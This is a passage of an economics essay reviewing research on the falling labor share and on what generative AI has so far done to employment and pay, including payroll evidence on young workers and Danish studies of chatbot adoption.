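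Weaker bargaining by workers would lower the labor share through θ. This would be a problem for the disempowerment argument, which assumes that people lose their income before their power. The evidence that weaker bargaining caused the decline is mixed. The fraction of employees with the right to bargain collectively has fallen by about 7 points in the average rich country since the early 2000s, but the labor share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where that fraction stayed high. Minimum wages fell relative to typical pay in the United States, France and Australia and rose in Canada, South Korea and Spain, but the labor share fell in all six countries. The evidence for trade as a cause is also mixed. Textbook theory predicts that opening to trade lowers the labor share in rich countries and raises it in poorer ones, but the labor share has also fallen in China, India and Mexico.

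### Displacement, new tasks and double counting

In a 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure automation's part directly. They took the change in each industry's labor share and subtracted the part that changes in wages and capital costs could explain. They counted a negative remainder over a five-year period as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement, the effect of new tasks. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labor demand by about 0.5 percent a year, and reinstatement raised it by the same amount. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement grew to 0.7 percent a year while reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent.

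As in their study of wage inequality, Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation from the fall in the labor share, so these figures cannot show that automation caused the fall. The effects of displacement and new tasks would also partly offset each other when both occurred in the same industry and period. The article offers some independent support, since industries with more robots and more routine jobs had larger measured displacement. Automation therefore probably contributed to the fall, but this evidence does not establish how much.

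Published estimates of each cause are therefore hard to combine. Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield reviewed them in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) and found that they add up to more than the whole decline. Karabarbounis and Neiman's two halves already account for all of it, with none left to attribute to unions, trade or the displacement that Acemoglu and Restrepo measure. The total is too large partly because the causes overlap. Cheap computers can automate tasks, help large retailers expand and let them charge higher markups, so three studies may each attribute the same fall to a different cause. Many studies also compare industries or regions, which raises the same problem as adding up the local effects of robots. Karabarbounis considers technology the most plausible root cause, but says this is not necessarily the dominant view.

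### The fall since the pandemic

The latest decline in the US labor share began before generative AI could have had much effect on national income. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (June 2026), by economists at the New York Fed, compares business cycles and finds that the share had fallen 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level. In most cycles before 2000, the share jumped during the recession, declined in the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and did not meaningfully recover. The path after 2020 looks more like the pre-2000 pattern, except that the late rise has not come yet. As in the two previous downturns, the fall between 2019 and 2024 occurred within industries.

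The New York Fed's economists saw little reason to expect a different outcome this time. The data released since then are less reassuring. The labor share had seemed to level off but has now fallen for two more quarters. The second-quarter drop happened mainly because prices rose faster than pay, and it does not look like the result of a sudden wave of automation. In the business sector, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.4 percent and output per hour at only 1.2 percent, while the prices businesses received rose at 7.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

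### Whether a smaller share means lower wages

Workers can gain from a falling labor share if output grows enough, as the task model's wage equation shows. David Autor and B.N. Kausik argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this is the case in rich countries. For the United States between 1954 and 2019, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent, and that the share's decline produced 16 percent of real wage growth. They find that less labor-intensive production would also raise wages in the other eleven countries they studied.

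Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets. If a company's labor share falls because it has gained the power to charge more, its workers lose income with no gain in output to offset the loss. They acknowledge this limitation, but it is serious because markups may explain up to half of the decline in labor's share.

The estimate also depends on the units used for capital. When σ is 1, their equation implies that a 1 percent fall in the labor share changes wages by (labor share × ln k) − 1 percent, where k is capital per hour worked and ln is the natural logarithm. With a labor share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, ln k is 5.3 and wages rise by 2.2 percent, close to the published estimate. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, ln k is −1.6, and wages fall by 2 percent. Fitting the equation again in thousands would also change the estimate of σ, but the method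 does not ensure that the two wage estimates agree.

The theorem that the wage-maximizing labor share depends only on capital per worker still holds, since it does not depend on the share's numerical value, but calculating that value is a problem. In the task model, the effect of automation on output depends on how much cheaper a machine is than the worker it replaces. Using dollars in the equation means assuming that machines do newly automated tasks for one two-hundredth of the workers' cost, while using thousands of dollars means assuming that they cost five times as much as the workers, in which case no firm would buy them. Whether wages rise depends on the actual saving, which national accounts do not record.

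## What generative AI has done to jobs and pay so far

Generative AI produces text, code or images on request. Most studies date its arrival to November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers have used experiments, payroll records and surveys of firms to look for the technology's effects on work.

### From faster tasks to finished work

The earliest studies measured how much AI speeds up a single task. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes the best known of these studies. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a large call center that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant. Productivity rose 15 percent on average. Novices and less-skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled became no faster and gave slightly worse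 answers. In an early writing experiment, ChatGPT saved time for everyone and improved the work of the weaker writers. Both results suggested that AI would help beginners most.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognize AI-written code in the online work of 160,097 programmers. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. They found that this raised programmers' output by only 3.6 percent, and that nearly all of the gain went to experienced programmers.

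Newer tools have much larger effects on how much code people write. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of code changes they submitted by 40 percent. The cumulative increase reached 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and software releases by 30 percent. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app usage did not grow.

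This is probably because people still have to do the other steps. Suppose that writing code takes 40 percent of the time for a release, and planning, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the release takes 74 percent as long, so the same team can produce about 35 percent more releases.

Even when workers' finished output increases, employment may rise or fall. If 100 support agents become 15 percent more productive and customers call as often as before, the company needs only 87 agents. If cheaper support leads the company to handle 30 percent more calls, it needs 113. The result depends on whether the displacement effect or the productivity effect is larger, and an experiment that gives workers a fixed set of tasks can't measure either.

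### The payroll evidence on young workers

The most prominent evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. The study uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

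The study ranks occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work current AI could do or speed up. Its main measure starts from a government list of the tasks in each occupation. The language model GPT-4 rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' ratings. Dishwashers are at the bottom of the scale and computer occupations are near the top. A high score doesn't mean that anyone in the occupation uses AI.

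Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent. Government survey data support this finding. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

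Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there would have been 1,100 in June 2026 if employment had kept pace with the less exposed group. There were 890, which is 19 percent fewer:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19.

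The 19 percent is therefore a gap relative to other young workers, and the actual fall was 11 percent. Measured the same way, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The first version of the study gave a headline figure of 13 percent, which came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The employment gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. After 2022, young workers in both exposed and other occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Base pay differs little by exposure, even among new hires, but it excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the exposed occupations.

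The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its chatbot, Claude, to hand over tasks or to get help with them. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, and was flat or rising where they mainly use AI for help. This pattern is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, though use of one chatbot is an imperfect guide to what employers do.

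### How large the gap is outside the sample

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their most serious caveat is that the gap shrinks after controlling for each occupation's share of college graduates. In firms they could follow from 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. With the control, the difference is 9 points and only weakly distinguishable from zero. In the sample that starts in 2021, the control reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, and the margin of error easily includes zero.

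It is hard to say which estimate is better. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. If the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, the larger estimate, which lacks that control, overstates AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate in the data because exposed occupations employ so many graduates, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 percent.

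The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, where it isn't clearly different from zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ most in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young workers' employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Changes in the survey's weights explain some of the discrepancy. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19 percent figure should not be applied to all young Americans.

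### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

The main challenge to an AI explanation is that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then leveled off. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimates this risk, the likelihood that workers in an occupation claim unemployment benefits, using unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. The change closely follows interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Once the analysis accounts for interest rates, separating out the period after ChatGPT's release adds almost no explanatory power.

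Unemployment claims are a poor test of a hiring slowdown, however, because graduates who have never found a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, with job starts through December 2024. Before ChatGPT appeared, the graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already getting a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier graduates had. Their share of well-paid jobs was also smaller, which suggests the market for graduates had weakened more broadly.

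Job advertisements fit this account. Iscenko and Millet (2026) showed in *Looking for the Ladder* that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. A hiring freeze reduces employment with a delay, because a firm shrinks only when people leave and the firm doesn't replace them. On this view, the fall in employment after November 2022 resulted from decisions firms made before ChatGPT existed.

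The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* accepts that trends diverged early but disputes how much this explains. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 points came later and took young workers' relative employment in the most exposed occupations well below its 2018 and 2019 level.

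Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the estimated decline barely changed. This check is limited because the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. In a reply to critics published in February by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), they also noted that the measure doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones.

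In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Lee Tucker (2026) used employers' administrative records to compare industries within states. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. Tucker estimates that interest rate policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025.

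But Tucker also finds that hiring fell immediately after the release, which AI does not easily explain. The models of 2022 could do little of a junior employee's work, and few firms had adopted them. Even in the third quarter of 2025, only 12 percent of large businesses used AI to produce goods or services, according to the Census Bureau survey that Iscenko and Millet cite. Employers might have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, but other causes could explain the immediate drop at least as easily.

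The later part of the decline is harder to explain without AI. The gap kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, while AI tools became much better and more common. Frank and colleagues reply that a gradually widening gap is consistent with causes that predate ChatGPT, and that its sensitivity to education points to a weak market for graduates. They could be right, but their data on graduates' first jobs stop in 2024. Most plausibly, other forces started the decline and AI has since added to it, though nobody has measured AI's contribution.

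AI might also hurt young workers without replacing them, by leading employers to ask more of applicants for a first job. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) tested several explanations together for the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24, including fewer job openings and rising demand for AI jobs. It attributed about a third of the rise to growing demand for AI skills, Higher Ed Dive reported.

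### Comparing people who use AI with people who don't

Denmark has the best data on AI adoption, meaning actual use of AI by workers or firms, because researchers there can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They ran the survey at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024, with about 25,000 responses each time. The pay and hours records run through December 2024. The study updates their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

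Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who were not encouraged and did not use them. This gap existed before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that AI raised pay. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings and hours changed after November 2022, and found no effect on either. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result also holds for people who used chatbots daily and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

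Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their total hours or wage bills relative to others. Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but it did not fall more at these workplaces. Early-career workers' share of jobs in the exposed occupations, about 8 percent, fell by roughly 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The data rule out the possibility that a workplace's own encouragement lowered this share by more than a third of a point. Since 43 percent of workplaces encouraged use, such encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of the decline.

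Work itself did change. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Some people who never used chatbots also had new tasks, including teachers who had to detect AI-written homework. These tasks are an early sign of reinstatement, but the people doing them did not earn more. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who changed grew faster than those of other employed Danes. These users were too few to affect the average, and AI may not have caused their moves, since people in a new occupation may find chatbots more useful.

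American firms report little effect from AI so far. According to SIEPR, about 20 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey now use AI, and only 5 percent report any effect on employment, with gains as common as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 percent of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity.

### What each comparison can identify

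The American and Danish studies measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. An exposure study compares occupations or industries, so it can detect effects on firms that don't use AI, but it also picks up anything else that affects exposed occupations, such as interest rates or a weak market for graduates. An adoption study compares users with non-users in the same occupation, which removes these shared shocks, along with any effect of AI common to both groups.

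The Danish finding that young workers' employment fell no more at adopting workplaces counts against the idea that firms are replacing young people with the chatbots they have bought, but it doesn't rule out that AI reduced hiring everywhere. Suppose all employers cut their hiring of young programmers by 10 percent because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have started using it. An exposure study would show a 10 percent fall, and an adoption study would show no difference between firms. Both studies would give the same results if interest rates had caused the cut and AI had no effect.

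Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such shared effects are small. If AI hardly changes what adopters pay or how many people they employ, it should have little effect on their competitors. Nearly all the non-users they surveyed also said that AI had not affected their earnings. This is reasonable evidence about people with jobs, but everyone surveyed worked in one of the 11 occupations, so it doesn't cover graduates who were not hired.

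Adoption studies have the same selection problem as studies of firms that buy robots. SIEPR cites research in which employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI, but firms that are expanding anyway may be more likely to buy it. In contrast to the Danish study, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum found that junior employment at American adopters fell relative to other firms from 2023. They identified adopters by their advertisements for generative AI roles, which may miss firms that simply give their existing staff a chatbot.

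Exposure studies have also produced conflicting results. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, an essay by the co-author of one such study, describes a comparison of the same industries across US states. Texas oil companies, for example, employ more coders and marketers than those in Oklahoma, so they are more exposed to AI. The researchers expected to find job losses in the more exposed local industries and found "essentially the opposite". This is further evidence against general displacement. It doesn't contradict the payroll results for young workers, because an industry can add jobs while hiring fewer beginners.

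The Danish records end in December 2024, before autonomous coding agents became common, whereas the American payroll data run to June 2026. The Danish study is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little effect on their users' pay and hours, but it doesn't cover the more capable systems of 2026.

### Pay and the labor share

None of these studies links generative AI to a change in the labor share. To do so, researchers would need to know both what firms pay their workers and how much income the firms produce. The ADP records cover pay but not firms' output, and the Danish researchers had company accounts only up to 2022.

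The Danish finding of flat wage bills doesn't establish whether AI has lowered the labor share. The share has fallen at these firms if AI has raised their income, even though nobody lost a job or took a pay cut, but it is unchanged if AI has not yet done so.
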